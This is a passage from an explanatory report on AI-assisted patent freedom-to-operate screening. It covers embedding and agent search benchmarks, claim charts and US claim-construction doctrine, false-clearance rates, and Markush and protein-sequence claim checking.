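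Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tried several ways to improve the results:

- **Choice of text.** Title, abstract and claims together worked best for most models. The first claim alone was the weakest choice, although it usually matters most legally. A screen should therefore search the longer text and then check the claims of what it finds.
- **Adding BM25.** Combining its scores with those of the five best embedding models helped all five, but only by 0.002 to 0.015 on the same scale.
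- **Re-ranking.** Two general-purpose models that reread the top 100 results and reordered them made the best model's ranking worse, lowering its score from 0.197 to 0.174 and 0.130.
- **Extra training.** Training on a mixture of citations, category labels and matched passages from the collection made two of the models worse at finding patents across categories. A company that tunes a model on its own field may make its blind spots larger.

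Embeddings are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The 8-billion-parameter models processed about 80 patents a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, encoding all 3.5 million US patents in force would take about 12 hours and cost roughly $25 if the processor costs $2 an hour. The screen encodes these patents once and adds new ones as they appear. Encoding 10,000 candidate designs would take about two minutes more.

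A vector for a whole design measures overall resemblance, but a design literally infringes a claim only if it meets every element of that claim. Suppose a design has 20 features and meets all three elements of one claim. That claim covers the design but shares only 15% of its features. A second claim has 20 elements, of which the design meets 17. The design and the second claim have 23 different features between them and share 74% of these. A ranking by resemblance would put the second claim first, although the design literally infringes only the first. Embedding models do not count features, but they probably make the same kind of mistake.

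Searching for each feature separately reduces this problem. A screen could also search for every pair and trio of features. For 20 features, that makes 1,350 queries in total, which would take about 17 seconds to encode. Yousefiramandi and Cooney did not test queries built from parts of an invention, so it is unclear how much this would help.

### Agents that search, read and search again

Human searchers pick up a new term in one patent and use it in the next query, and a language model with search tools can do the same. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatEx-Gym to measure how well models do this.

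PatEx-Gym gives an agent one of 1,000 US patent applications as the applicant first filed it. The agent searches a collection of 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers, but sees only those published before the filing date. It can use Boolean queries, BM25 and BGE-M3, a general-purpose embedding model. The results show titles and abstracts, and the agent has to open a document to read its claims. After at most 50 steps, it writes a report like a patent examiner's, with a decision and the documents that support it. The collection includes all 2,946 patents and 178 papers that the real examiners cited in their first reports, and these serve as the answer key.

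Wang and colleagues measured recall at three points: the share of the cited documents that appeared anywhere in the agent's search results, the share the agent opened, and the share it used in its report.

| Model | In the results | Opened | Used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.6% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
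| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| PatEx-Agent | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

Even the best agent never found about half of the cited documents. It lost another 13 percentage points by not opening documents that its searches had returned, and only 3 points by opening documents but not using them. An FTO screen could probably avoid the 13-point loss by reading the claims of every patent it finds, since reading the claims of 100 patents costs about 15 cents at the assumed price.

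PatEx-Agent is Qwen3.5-4B after extra training on about 3,000 selected examples of patent searches by a stronger model. The training raised the share of cited documents in its results from 23.2% to 38.7%, close to that of much larger models. Training the same model on 3,000 searches picked at random from the same pool did not improve the share of cited documents it used in its reports.

A screen's correct decisions are not good evidence that it searched thoroughly. Qwen3.6-27B agreed with the examiner's final decision most often, in 87.6% of cases, but used only 19.5% of the documents the examiner had cited.

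Wang and colleagues also compared the agents with single searches that involve no reasoning. To make the comparison fair, they ranked the patents each agent found and counted only the first 10 or 100.

| Method | Cited patents in first 10 | Cited patents in first 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 12.8% | 23.9% |
| BGE-M3 | 16.0% | 31.9% |
| PatEmbed-Large | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with search tools | 19.3% | 45.7% |

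PatEmbed-Large, an embedding model trained on patents, did as well with one query as the best agent did with many. But the agent had weaker tools, and the best of them, BGE-M3, finds only 31.9% by itself. Rewriting queries and combining tools therefore seems to have added about 14 percentage points.

In a test with the small Qwen3.5-4B, giving the agent the better embedding model raised the share of cited documents in its results only from 23.2% to 24.6%, while the share it used fell slightly. A stronger agent might benefit more. Until someone shows that, it makes sense to run a patent-trained embedding model on every candidate and save the slower agent for the shortlist. If the two methods miss different patents, using both on the shortlist will find more than using either alone.

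### What the scores measure

Chikkamath and colleagues use a public competition run by the US patent office to show that high scores on patent-search tests can be misleading. Entrants had to write a query of at most 50 words and operators that would retrieve the 50 patents most similar to a given one. The top score was 99.89 out of 100. The winners had two advantages that a real searcher lacks. They noticed that the counting program split queries at spaces, so they joined terms with hyphens and made a nine-term query count as one word. They also had the answers in advance and could look for combinations of words that occur in only one patent.

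An embedding model had chosen the 50 similar patents in the answer key. When Chikkamath and colleagues tried a different, well-regarded embedding model, it found at most 31.5% of them. Because no expert had checked which patents were relevant, this result may only mean that the two models measure similarity differently.

Their most striking result is less convincing. They reproduced the sixth-placed team's method and report that its score fell from 72.7 to 15.0 when they ran the same queries on another search engine, Solr. But none of the Solr runs has a correct result below rank ten, which is what would happen if Solr had returned only ten results per query, its default. Within the first ten results, the score still fell substantially, from 99.9 to 75.2.

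PatEx-Gym avoids the worst of these faults. Its answers come from human examiners and are hidden from the agents, and its comparison includes simple methods such as BM25. It is still only a proxy for an FTO search, because examiners look for earlier disclosures rather than claims in force.

In Soltmann's example, a competitor holds a patent on a telephone with a case and an extensible antenna, and someone else designs one that also has a self-focusing camera lens. An examiner assessing the new telephone will look hard for earlier documents about the lens. A freedom-to-operate search has to find the competitor's claim, which does not mention a lens.

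Examiners' citations are also incomplete. Examiners have little reason to keep looking once they have found enough to reject an application, and those in PatEx-Gym cited only about three patents per application. An agent gets no credit for finding an equally relevant patent that the examiner left out, so its true recall could be higher or lower than 48.7%. An FTO search has to go further than an examiner's, because any patent it misses may block the product.

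An FTO search can ignore expired and foreign patents, which makes it easier than PatEx-Gym's task, but two other differences make it harder. PatEx-Gym's collection has a million patents, while the European Patent Office's free database has more than 150 million documents, and a larger collection has more irrelevant patents to crowd out the right ones. PatEx-Gym's queries are also patent applications, written in the same style as the documents they have to match, while an agent's design may begin as source code or a circuit layout.

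The scores are therefore more useful for choosing between search methods than for estimating how many blocking patents a screen would miss. The best embedding models clearly beat BM25 in both studies, and that advantage probably carries over to FTO, but several of the weaker models that Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested did worse than BM25. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by using products that courts have found to infringe.

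## Comparing a design with a patent claim

A search only produces patents to read. The next step is to use a claim chart to decide whether the design falls under any of their claims. Filling in the chart takes legal judgement as well as technical knowledge.

### A claim chart for a drawer damper

Suppose an agent designs a damper that stops a kitchen drawer from slamming, and a search finds a US patent on a similar device. In this invented example, claim 1 of the patent reads:

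> A damper for a drawer, comprising: a housing fixed to a cabinet; a piston that slides in the housing; a fluid in the housing that slows the piston; a coil spring that returns the piston to its starting position; and a rubber cap on the outer end of the piston.

| Element | Feature of the agent's damper | Literally met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housing fixed to a cabinet | Plastic cylinder screwed to the cabinet | Yes |
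| Piston that slides in the housing | Plastic piston | Yes |
| Fluid in the housing that slows the piston | Air, which escapes slowly through a small hole | Yes, if "fluid" includes air |
| Coil spring that returns the piston | Bent strip of spring steel | No |
| Rubber cap on the outer end of the piston | Rubber cap | Yes |

A bent strip is not a coil, so the damper does not literally infringe the claim, whatever "fluid" means. It could still infringe if the strip is equivalent to a coil spring and "fluid" includes air. In everyday speech "fluid" usually means a liquid, but engineers use it for gases too.

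### What the words mean

The leading US case on this kind of question is *Phillips v. AWH Corporation* (2005), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases. Edward Phillips had patented steel wall panels for buildings such as prisons, and claim 1 required "internal steel baffles extending inwardly from the steel shell walls". The parties disputed whether a baffle at a right angle to the wall counted.

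The trial judge ruled that right-angled baffles did not count because the patent's text and drawings showed baffles only at other angles. On appeal, two of three judges agreed with the result but relied instead on passages about baffles angled to deflect bullets. The full court then reheard the case, and nine of its twelve judges decided that right-angled baffles did count. Claim 2 separately required baffles angled to deflect bullets, which would have been redundant if claim 1 already required this. The description also gave the baffles other purposes, such as supporting the wall and dividing its interior into compartments.

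The Federal Circuit gives a claim term the meaning it would have had, on the filing date, to a person skilled in the field who had read the whole patent. The wording of the claims comes first. The description is usually "the single best guide to the meaning of a disputed term", and the prosecution history, the record of the applicant's exchanges with the patent office, can also help. Dictionaries and expert witnesses carry less weight. A dictionary collects every meaning of a word, so a court that starts from one tends to read claims too broadly. A court can also read a claim too narrowly by limiting it to the examples in the description. The Federal Circuit admits that it can be hard to tell whether a court is interpreting a term or adding a limit to it.

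Suppose every drawing in the damper patent shows oil, but claim 2 adds "wherein the fluid is a liquid". The reasoning in *Phillips* suggests that "fluid" in claim 1 includes air, since claim 2 would otherwise add nothing. If the description stated that the housing must contain no gas, "fluid" would probably exclude air, because an inventor can give up part of a term's ordinary meaning.

A screen therefore has to read the whole patent to interpret a claim. If a patent runs to 15,000 tokens, reading it costs 1.5 cents at the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier. An agent can afford that for every patent a search returns, but reading all 3.5 million US patents in force this way would cost $52,500 per design.

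Judges often disagree about what a claim means, even with the whole patent in front of them. In *Phillips*, Judges Lourie and Newman joined the parts of the opinion that set out the method but not the part that applied it to the baffles. In the years around that ruling, the Federal Circuit overturned roughly a third of the trial-court readings it reviewed. Its judges have also disagreed about how much weight to give a trial judge's reading. In *Lighting Ballast v. Philips Electronics* (2014), six voted to keep deciding the meaning of claims afresh on appeal and four dissented. The Supreme Court has since required some deference to trial judges' findings of fact.

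The error rate for ordinary claim terms should be lower than a third, because parties appeal the close questions and are unlikely to litigate a word like "piston". But where a term is open to dispute, a screen cannot determine its meaning with more certainty than the courts can. The cautious approach is to record each reasonable reading and clear the design only if the element is absent under the broadest of them.

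### Substitutes for an element

Under the doctrine of equivalents, the owner of the damper patent can argue that the steel strip is close enough to a coil spring. US courts commonly apply the function-way-result test, under which a substitute is equivalent if it does much the same job as the claimed element, in much the same way and with much the same result. They may also ask whether the differences are insubstantial.

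The strip has the same function as the coil, which is to push the piston back out when the drawer opens. It works in much the same way, by storing energy in deformed steel and then releasing it. The result is a piston ready for the next time the drawer closes. A court would probably find the strip equivalent to the coil.

If the agent replaced the strip with two magnets that repel each other, they would perform the same function with the same result but in a different way, so the owner would have a weaker case. The safest change would be to omit the return mechanism and let the user pull the piston out by hand, because courts do not allow the doctrine of equivalents to remove an element from a claim entirely. To avoid a claim, an agent should therefore try to leave an element out before it looks for a replacement.

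Concessions the applicant made to obtain the patent also limit which equivalents it covers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Festo Corp. v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co.* (2002), the patent owner had amended an application for an industrial device after the examiner rejected it. The amended claim required a pair of one-way sealing rings and a magnetizable outer sleeve. A competitor's device had a single two-way ring and a non-magnetizable sleeve.

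The Supreme Court held that narrowing a claim to satisfy any requirement of patent law can limit equivalents. Courts presume that the applicant gave up everything between the old wording and the new. The owner can rebut this by showing that:

- nobody could have foreseen the equivalent at the time of the amendment;
- the reason for the amendment had little to do with the equivalent; or
- for some other reason, the applicant could not reasonably have been expected to describe it.

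The Federal Circuit's later ruling in the same dispute, *Festo Corporation v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co* (2007), made the first of these harder to show by holding that an alternative can be foreseeable even if the applicant did not know it would pass the test for equivalence.

Claims with identical wording can therefore have different legal effects. Each row below describes a possible history of the damper patent, and claim 1 has the same final wording in all three.

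| History of the patent | Does the damper with the steel strip infringe? |
| --- | --- |
| The claim always required a coil spring, and the description mentions no other kind | Probably, by equivalence |
| The claim first required "a spring", and the applicant changed this to "a coil spring" after the examiner cited a damper with a steel strip | No, because the applicant gave up steel strips |
| The claim always required a coil spring, but the description mentions a steel strip as an alternative | No, because an owner who describes an alternative without claiming it leaves it free for others |

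In the second case the owner could hardly call steel strips unforeseeable, since the examiner had just pointed one out.

A screen that reads only the claims cannot distinguish these patents. It could flag every design that has a substitute for a missing element, then read the prosecution history only for those claims. The rules also vary by country, so a design that does not infringe the American claim may still infringe a corresponding patent elsewhere. Japan has its own five-condition test for equivalents, and China compares each feature separately.

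### Why one wrong "absent" is enough

Since one absent element is enough to clear a design, a single mistake can clear a design that the claim covers.

Suppose that a claim has eight elements, that the design meets all of them, and that the screen has an independent 5% chance of wrongly calling each one absent. It gets all eight right with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%. The chance of a false clearance is therefore

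1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%.

| Elements in the claim | False clearances at 1% error per element | False clearances at 5% error per element |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% |

The 5% is only an illustration, but the table shows that a chart can be 95% accurate line by line and still be a poor basis for clearance. To bring false clearances down to 1% for an eight-element claim, the screen could wrongly call a met element absent only about once in 800 times. At least the screen is less likely to falsely clear a design against short claims, which are the most dangerous to a designer.

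Wrongly marking an element as present does less damage than wrongly marking one as absent, because the screen often still clears the claim by correctly finding another element absent. If the design lacks two elements, the screen raises a false alarm only if it misses both absences. With an independent 5% chance of missing each, this happens 0.25% of the time. A single wrong "absent" always clears the claim. It usually clears the dependent claims too, since there is no reason to check claims that build on claim 1 once it has been ruled out.

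The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The false clearance rate for eight elements would be 5% if a mistake on one element always came with mistakes on all the others, perhaps because the model had misunderstood the whole design. It would be 40% if the model never made two mistakes on the same claim. The true rate is between the two.

One remedy is to have two models judge each element and count it as absent only if both find it absent. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly call an element absent is 0.25%, and the false clearance rate for eight elements falls to about 2%. Two models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A stricter rule could clear a design only if at least two elements are absent.

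The screen should also base a clearance on the element most clearly absent, not the first missing one it finds. If the agent's damper had a steel strip instead of a coil and no cap of any kind, the missing cap would be the better reason to clear it, because the strip could be equivalent to the coil.

### Machine-checked proofs about claim charts

In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, George Koomullil describes a system intended to make this kind of analysis more reliable by using Lean 4, a proof assistant. People write mathematical proofs in Lean, and a small program of about 5,000 lines checks each step.

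A language model first splits a claim into elements and records how they depend on one another. For example, "memory devices mounted to the printed circuit board" depends on there being a circuit board. The result is a graph with elements as nodes and dependencies as arrows. Other software divides the product's documentation into passages and gives each pair of an element v and a passage s a match score between 0 and 1,

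M(v, s) = α × word overlap + (1 − α) × embedding similarity,

where α sets the balance between the two. The element's score β(v) is its highest match with any passage.

The system uses these scores in two ways. For a general measure of how well a claim matches a product, it calculates a weighted average called coverage, in which an element counts as zero if anything it depends on scores below a threshold θ. For freedom to operate, it ignores the graph and applies a simpler rule:

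return "Clear" if β(v) < θ for at least one element v; otherwise return "Risk".

A "risk" result means only that the system could not rule out infringement. A "clear" result comes with a certificate intended as formal proof that, if the scores are right, the product does not meet the whole claim.

| Part of the analysis | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The graph of elements contains no loops | Machine-checked |
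| Coverage follows from the scores by the stated formula and lies between 0 and 100% | Machine-checked |
| "Clear" means that no full match exists, given the scores | Informal proof sketch |
| The language model split the claim correctly | Taken on trust |
| The scores show whether the product meets each element | Taken on trust |

The strongest guarantees are therefore about coverage, which matters little for freedom to operate. A product that meets 14 of 15 elements may have high coverage and still not literally infringe. The clearance rule is so simple that an informal proof is probably good enough, and Lean can still check each certificate individually. But a certificate only proves that a score is below a threshold. In one of Koomullil's invented examples, a claim requires a filter that reduces high-frequency noise, and the product is an amplifier with no filter. The filter element scores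 0.58, below the threshold of 0.65, so the system returns "Clear". The certificate cannot show that the amplifier has no filter.

Under this rule, if each element that the product meets has an independent 5% chance of scoring below 0.65, the system will wrongly clear 34% of the eight-element claims that cover the product. Each false clearance would come with a valid certificate. A lower threshold would reduce false clearances but cause more false alarms. At 0.55, the system would wrongly treat the amplifier as having a filter.

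There are several reasons why a met element might score too low:

- **Missing evidence.** The system treats a feature that the documentation does not mention as absent. A summary of the agent's damper that left out the rubber cap could clear the whole claim.
- **Different words.** "Air escapes through a small hole" has few words in common with "a fluid in the housing that slows the piston", although the air probably meets that element.
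- **An invented element.** If the language model adds a requirement that is not in the claim, the product may well lack it. Leaving out a real requirement is less dangerous for clearance, because it gives the rule one less reason to clear the product.

A similarity score can also be high when a design lacks an element of the claim. For example, a data sheet that advertises a damper with "no coil spring" still contains the words "coil spring".

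"Clear" covers only literal infringement. A separate procedure handles equivalents. It removes evidence about alternatives that the applicant gave up, then scores the function, way and result of each element against a lower threshold. People or language models have to supply most of the legal judgements, including what the applicant gave up and whether an equivalent was foreseeable. For this reason, Koomullil describes the procedure's guarantees as weaker than the others.

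The only full case study uses an invented patent claim with 15 elements, covering a memory module. Two of the claim's terms can be read broadly or narrowly. Under the broad reading, every element scores at least 0.77, so the clearance rule would return "Risk". Under the narrow reading, the two elements containing those terms score 0.58 and 0.52, and the rule would return "Clear". The result therefore depends on the reading, which the system takes as an input. Koomullil leaves testing on decided court cases for future work, so there is no evidence yet of how often a "Clear" would be right.

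The system's main practical benefit is probably that its certificates record the element and score behind each clearance, so a lawyer can go straight to that element. A screen could keep this feature but replace the similarity scores with a language model that reads the whole patent, explains why an element is absent and points to the relevant part of the design. It would not need a proof assistant, because a line of ordinary code can check whether any element is absent.

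### Measuring how broad a claim is

If a search returns hundreds of patents, it makes sense to spend the most effort on broad claims, which are more likely to cover a design. Researchers have often used the number of words in a claim as a rough measure, since each added requirement makes the claim longer and narrower. Ragot (2023), in *A novel approach to measuring the scope of patent claims*, proposes using a language model instead. The model estimates the probability p(C) of the claim's text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The breadth of the claim is then

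S(C) = 1 / (−log p(C)).

The less likely a text is, the more information it contains, and a claim that takes more information to define should be narrower. "Quantum computer" and "computing device" both have two words, but "quantum computer" is less likely and covers less. If every word were equally likely, the formula for scope would reduce to a word count.

Ragot, a Swiss patent attorney, tested the idea with older models such as GPT-2. GPT-2 was the only model that correctly ranked eight 25-word claims to a pencil with an eraser from broadest to narrowest. On about 6,000 pairs of terms such as "motor" and "electric motor", it correctly scored the general term as broader in 90.5% of cases on average, compared with 43.8% for word counts. But a table of word frequencies got 90.3%, so most of that success did not require a language model.

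The measure still depends heavily on length. Across nine series of claims, its correlation with character count was 0.97. Two versions of the same eraser claim, one of 17 words and one of 26, should have had equal breadth, but GPT-2's scores for them differed by 17%, compared with 53% for word counts. The model also usually scored the long-winded term "information processing system" as narrower than the specific kinds of computer it includes, though adding some context helped. An applicant could therefore make a broad claim look narrow by choosing unusual words.

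Ragot suggests ranking the results of a freedom-to-operate search by both claim breadth and a relevance score. This seems a reasonable way to decide which patents to read first, but not which to skip, because a narrow claim can still cover the design. Newer language models can also split a claim into elements, and counting them may be a simpler way to estimate breadth than using the probability of the text.

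A design agent could measure a claim's breadth more directly, as the share of its own candidates that meet every element of the claim. If a claim covers 3,000 of 10,000 candidate dampers, paying a lawyer to interpret it carefully is probably worthwhile. If it covers only one, the agent can drop that candidate.

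## Screening molecules and proteins

In chemistry it is often possible to count the designs a claim covers. Many drug patents contain a Markush claim, named after Eugene Markush, a dye manufacturer who obtained a US patent with one in 1924. The claim gives a structure that all the compounds share, called the scaffold, and lists the groups of atoms that may occupy each variable position, usually labelled R1, R2 and so on. A claim with four variable positions that allow 20, 15, 10 and 30 groups covers

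20 × 15 × 10 × 30 = 90,000 compounds.

The applicant might have made 200 of these and described them in the patent. Perhaps nobody has ever made or named the other 89,800, but anyone who makes one of them while the patent is in force infringes it.

Real claims are often broader. According to slides by WIPO, a group may also attach at any of several points, part of the structure may repeat, or the claim may use a generic term instead of a list. "An alkyl group with one to six carbon atoms" covers 33 groups, so using it in place of the 20 options at the first position would raise the total to 148,500. A term like "heteroaryl", which covers a whole class of ring systems, has no fixed list of members.

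### Looking up exact compounds

The simplest patent filter checks whether a molecule appears in a database of compounds from patents. Shimizu, Ohta and colleagues (2023) built such a filter into a molecule generator, described in *AI-driven molecular generation of not-patented pharmaceutical compounds using world open patent data*. They started with 20 million compounds from SureChEMBL, a public database of structures extracted from patents, and kept those from drug-related patents. They also removed 2.7 million structures that software had read from drawings, because some were wrong. This left 10,720,835 compounds.

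For each new molecule, the program computes an InChIKey, a 27-character code derived from the structure, and looks for the same code in the database. The generator receives a reward of 1 if there is no match and 0 if there is one, so it learns to avoid listed compounds. Checking 10,000 molecules against a million patent compounds took 7.9 seconds, compared with 3.8 hours for a standard method that compares structural features. The generator produced at least 250,000 molecules in a 24-hour run. With the most effective setting, fewer than 3,000 of the first 250,000 were in the database.

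The other 247,000 may still not be free to use. WIPO (2023) points out that InChIKeys work only for fully specified compounds, not Markush structures. If a patent names 200 of the 90,000 compounds it claims, the lookup finds 0.2% of them. Changing one atom of a listed compound produces a different InChIKey, so the new molecule earns the full reward even if it falls under the same claim.

Shimizu and colleagues also ran the generator with the opposite reward, to find compounds in the database. About a fifth of its output had a similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a listed compound. They suggest that the near matches could be unpatented molecules with the desired activity. But applicants write Markush claims to cover close relatives of the compounds they have made, and Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether a compound was in the database. The review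 *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* also warns that absence from a patent database does not establish freedom to operate.

The lookup can also reject molecules unnecessarily. The database contains compounds that patents mention, whether or not the patents claim them or are still in force. The generator reproduced diclofenac, for example, a painkiller sold since the 1970s whose original patent expired long ago. A match is a reason to read the patent before deciding whether to drop the molecule.

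### How Markush search works

A Markush search can check a molecule without listing all 90,000 compounds. It looks for the scaffold inside the molecule, separates the pieces attached at the variable positions, and compares each piece with the options for that position. The example has only 20 + 15 + 10 + 30 = 75 options. If any piece is not among the options for its position, the molecule does not literally infringe the claim, because under the all-elements rule each variable position counts as an element.

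A symmetrical scaffold can cause a screen to miss a molecule that a patent claim covers. Suppose R1 and R2 sit at equivalent positions, and the claim allows chlorine or fluorine at R1 and requires methyl at R2. A molecule with methyl on the left and chlorine on the right meets the claim, but a program that tries only the left-hand position as R1 will find no match. A screen should therefore clear a molecule only if no assignment of its groups to R1 and R2 fits the claim.

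All this requires someone to have made the claims searchable. WIPO's *Markush search now available in PATENTSCOPE* describes a free service based on formulas that the company Clarivate captures from patents. It covers the five largest patent offices and published international applications. The service is updated every three months, so a screen that relied on it would need another way to check the newest patents.

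Slides from WIPO (2021) describe a simple, fast search that has limited recall and accepts only an exact compound, and a slower one that finds more. The index reduced every repeating group to a single repetition, so a claim to a chain of one to six units would look like a claim to one unit unless the searcher allowed for this.

### PatentFinder

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent System for Automated Molecular Patent Infringement Assessment*, present PatentFinder, which judges whether a given patent covers a given molecule. It divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

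1. The **Planner** receives the patent and the molecule, decides which agent to call next and writes the final report.
2. The **Sketch Extractor** finds the claimed Markush structures and the text that defines their variable positions.
3. The **Substituents Matcher** works out which piece of the molecule occupies each position.
4. The **Requirements Examinator** compares each piece with the permitted options and checks any conditions on the whole molecule, such as its number of atoms.
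5. The **Fact Checker** confirms that the requirements the other agents used really are in the patent, and sends the work back if they are not.

The Fact Checker therefore helps to prevent false clearances based on invented elements.

Two specialised chemistry models help the agents. MarkushParser turns a drawing of a Markush structure into a line of text, and its developers tuned it on 515 hand-labelled drawings. MarkushMatcher proposes which piece of the molecule belongs at each position. Shi and colleagues trained it on about 847,000 artificial examples, made by attaching known groups to Markush scaffolds and recording where each one went. It got every piece right in 66.8% of 1,000 test cases, whereas a rule-based program solved almost none of them. Because MarkushMatcher made mistakes in the other third, the Substituents Matcher treats its answers as suggestions and checks them against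 the patent.

To test the whole system, Shi and colleagues created MolPatent-240, a set of 240 molecule-patent pairs from 70 patents. The covered molecules were examples from the patents or new molecules that people had designed to fit the claims. The team made the uncovered molecules by changing a few atoms in covered ones until they no longer fitted the claims. Three drug-discovery experts checked the results.

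The published percentages imply 104 covered and 136 uncovered pairs. PatentFinder caught 83.7% of the covered molecules and cleared 84.6% of the uncovered ones, so it made 17 false clearances and raised 21 false alarms. The last column below follows from the same figures.

| Method | Covered molecules caught | Uncovered molecules cleared | Share of clearances that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
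| PatentFinder | 83.7% | 84.6% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text and drawings | 99.0% | 32.4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, text and drawings | 96.1% | 26.9% | 10% |
| OpenAI o1, text and MarkushParser's output | 80.6% | 61.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, patent as a PDF | 17.3% | 94.9% | 40% |
| Similarity to the scaffold above 0.5 | 90.4% | 31.6% | 19% |

PatentFinder was the most accurate overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer covered molecules. Claude flagged most of the molecules, including two-thirds of the uncovered ones, and missed only one that was covered. When it cleared a molecule, it was usually right, so an agent with thousands of candidates might do better with Claude as a first filter. However, one miss in 104 is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Claude's reasoning was also poor. In one worked example, it reached the right answer after mistaking one group for chlorine and failing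 to identify three others.

PatentFinder was given the relevant patent in every case, so the test does not show whether a screen built on it would find that patent. Some of the covered molecules were examples from the patents, which a simple lookup might have caught, but the uncovered molecules were near misses, which are harder to clear than unrelated compounds. The labels also leave out the doctrine of equivalents. In practice, a patent would cover far fewer than 43% of the molecules an agent compares with it, which changes what these error rates imply for screening large numbers of molecules.

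### Newer results on reading the claims

The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at comparing a molecule with a claim, but reading the claim is still difficult. In *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*, Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026) trained one model to read drawings of single molecules and another, MarkushGlyph, to read Markush structures. The single-molecule model read 93.8% of 5,719 drawings from US patents without error. MarkushGlyph read 54.7% to 64.1% without error, depending on the test set.

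General-purpose models did much worse on the same Markush drawings. GPT-5.6-sol read 14.9% to 40.8% of them without error, and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 6.8%. Part of the difficulty was the notation, since a short explanation of the format raised Claude's score on the largest test set to 25.9%. *MarkushGrapher-2* (2026) introduced that set, which contains hand-labelled structures from the world's five largest patent offices.

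Andonian and colleagues did not score how well models read the text that defines the variable positions, so a model could read the drawing perfectly and still misread "R1 is an alkyl group with one to six carbon atoms". They also found that an older scoring method sometimes accepts answers with R1 and R2 swapped. Such a swap is a serious error in a screen because it can make a covered molecule appear to have the wrong group at both positions.

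In a test described in *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), three older tools for reading chemical drawings were given 163 Markush drawings. They almost never produced a variable position, so at least one of the three read the drawing correctly in only 3.7% of cases. A screen that used such a tool could record a claim to thousands of compounds as a claim to one.

Language models also have trouble filling in the variable positions. In *R-GroundBench*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models a Markush structure and an instruction such as "replace R1 with 4-chlorophenyl", and asked them to pick the resulting molecule from four options. Models scored over 90% when the wrong options had different scaffolds, but 56–66% when all four shared a scaffold and the instruction described the group instead of naming it. Without options, most models wrote the correct molecule less than 20% of the time. A screen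 has to do the reverse and take a finished molecule apart, but this also depends on tracking which group belongs where.

Checking a screen's reading of a patent's main claim against the patent's own examples would be an easy way to catch some of these errors, including many swapped labels and missing variable positions. A patent usually describes compounds the applicant has made, and most of them should fall under the main claim. If the screen's reading excludes most of them, it is probably wrong. This check would not work for every patent, since applicants sometimes narrow their claims during examination and leave some examples outside.

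Commercial tools already combine these steps. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) describes PharmMaster, an agent in production use that reconstructs the scope of Markush claims and compares candidate molecules with it. A buyer should ask how often such a tool wrongly clears a molecule that a patent covers, because an overall accuracy figure may not show this.

### Proteins and sequence identity

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so its structure can be written as a string of letters, one for each of 20 kinds. Patents often claim every protein that is at least, say, 90% identical to a listed sequence. For a chain of 300 amino acids, this allows up to 30 changes. Counting substitutions alone, the claim covers about

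C(300, 30) × 19^30 ≈ 4 × 10^79 sequences,

where C(300, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 positions out of 300. Despite this enormous number, the claim is easy to check. A program lines up the two sequences, counts the positions that match and divides by the length.

Whether a claim covers a design can still depend on how the patent defines identity. Suppose a design is a listed protein of 300 amino acids with the last 30 removed. It is 100% identical over the part that lines up, but only 90% identical over the full length of the listed protein. A claim that requires 95% identity would cover the design if identity is measured over the aligned part, but not if it is measured over the full length. If the patent does not specify which to use, the screen should use the higher figure.

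Antibody claims often specify only the short loops that touch the target. Two antibodies can be very similar overall but still differ in those loops, so the screen has to compare the loops separately.

### Claims by function and *Amgen v. Sanofi*

Other claims describe what a protein does without specifying its sequence. Amgen had two US patents on antibodies that bind to particular places on PCSK9, a protein that interferes with the removal of LDL cholesterol from the blood, and block that effect. The claims covered every antibody that did this. The patents gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies, along with two general methods for finding more. Sanofi and its partner Regeneron sold a competing antibody with a different sequence, and accepted that it infringed the claims if they were valid.

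In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously held Amgen's antibody claims invalid. A US patent must enable skilled people to make and use the whole range of what it claims, and the Court wrote that "the more one claims, the more one must enable." A patent may require some reasonable experimentation, but Amgen's methods amounted to trial and error across a vast number of possible antibodies.

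Amgen had sued in 2014, so for nine years a careful screen would have had to flag any antibody that met the functional description, however unusual its sequence. The ruling makes broad functional claims easier to challenge in the United States but does not prohibit them. Each granted claim is presumed valid until a court or the patent office decides otherwise, so a screen should still flag it and note that a lawyer may be able to challenge it.

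Searching by sequence will not find these claims reliably, so the agent's brief is a better place to start. If the brief is to design an antibody that blocks PCSK9, any successful design will fall within a claim to blocking PCSK9. The screen should turn the design objective into search terms and look for patents on the target, the binding site and the effect. A laboratory test may then be needed to determine whether a particular design meets the claim, for example by showing exactly where it binds. If the patent is in force, the test itself could infringe, since it involves making the antibody.

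### OpenCRISPR-1

OpenCRISPR-1 shows how much depends on the kind of patent claim. The company Profluent used language models to design this gene editor, which consists of a protein that cuts DNA and a guide RNA that determines where it cuts. It resembles CRISPR-Cas9, whose best-known version uses SpCas9, a protein from the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*. According to *The recognition pathway*, a law article on AI-designed gene editors, the new protein differs from SpCas9 at 403 amino acids. SpCas9 has 1,368, so the two are about 71% identical.

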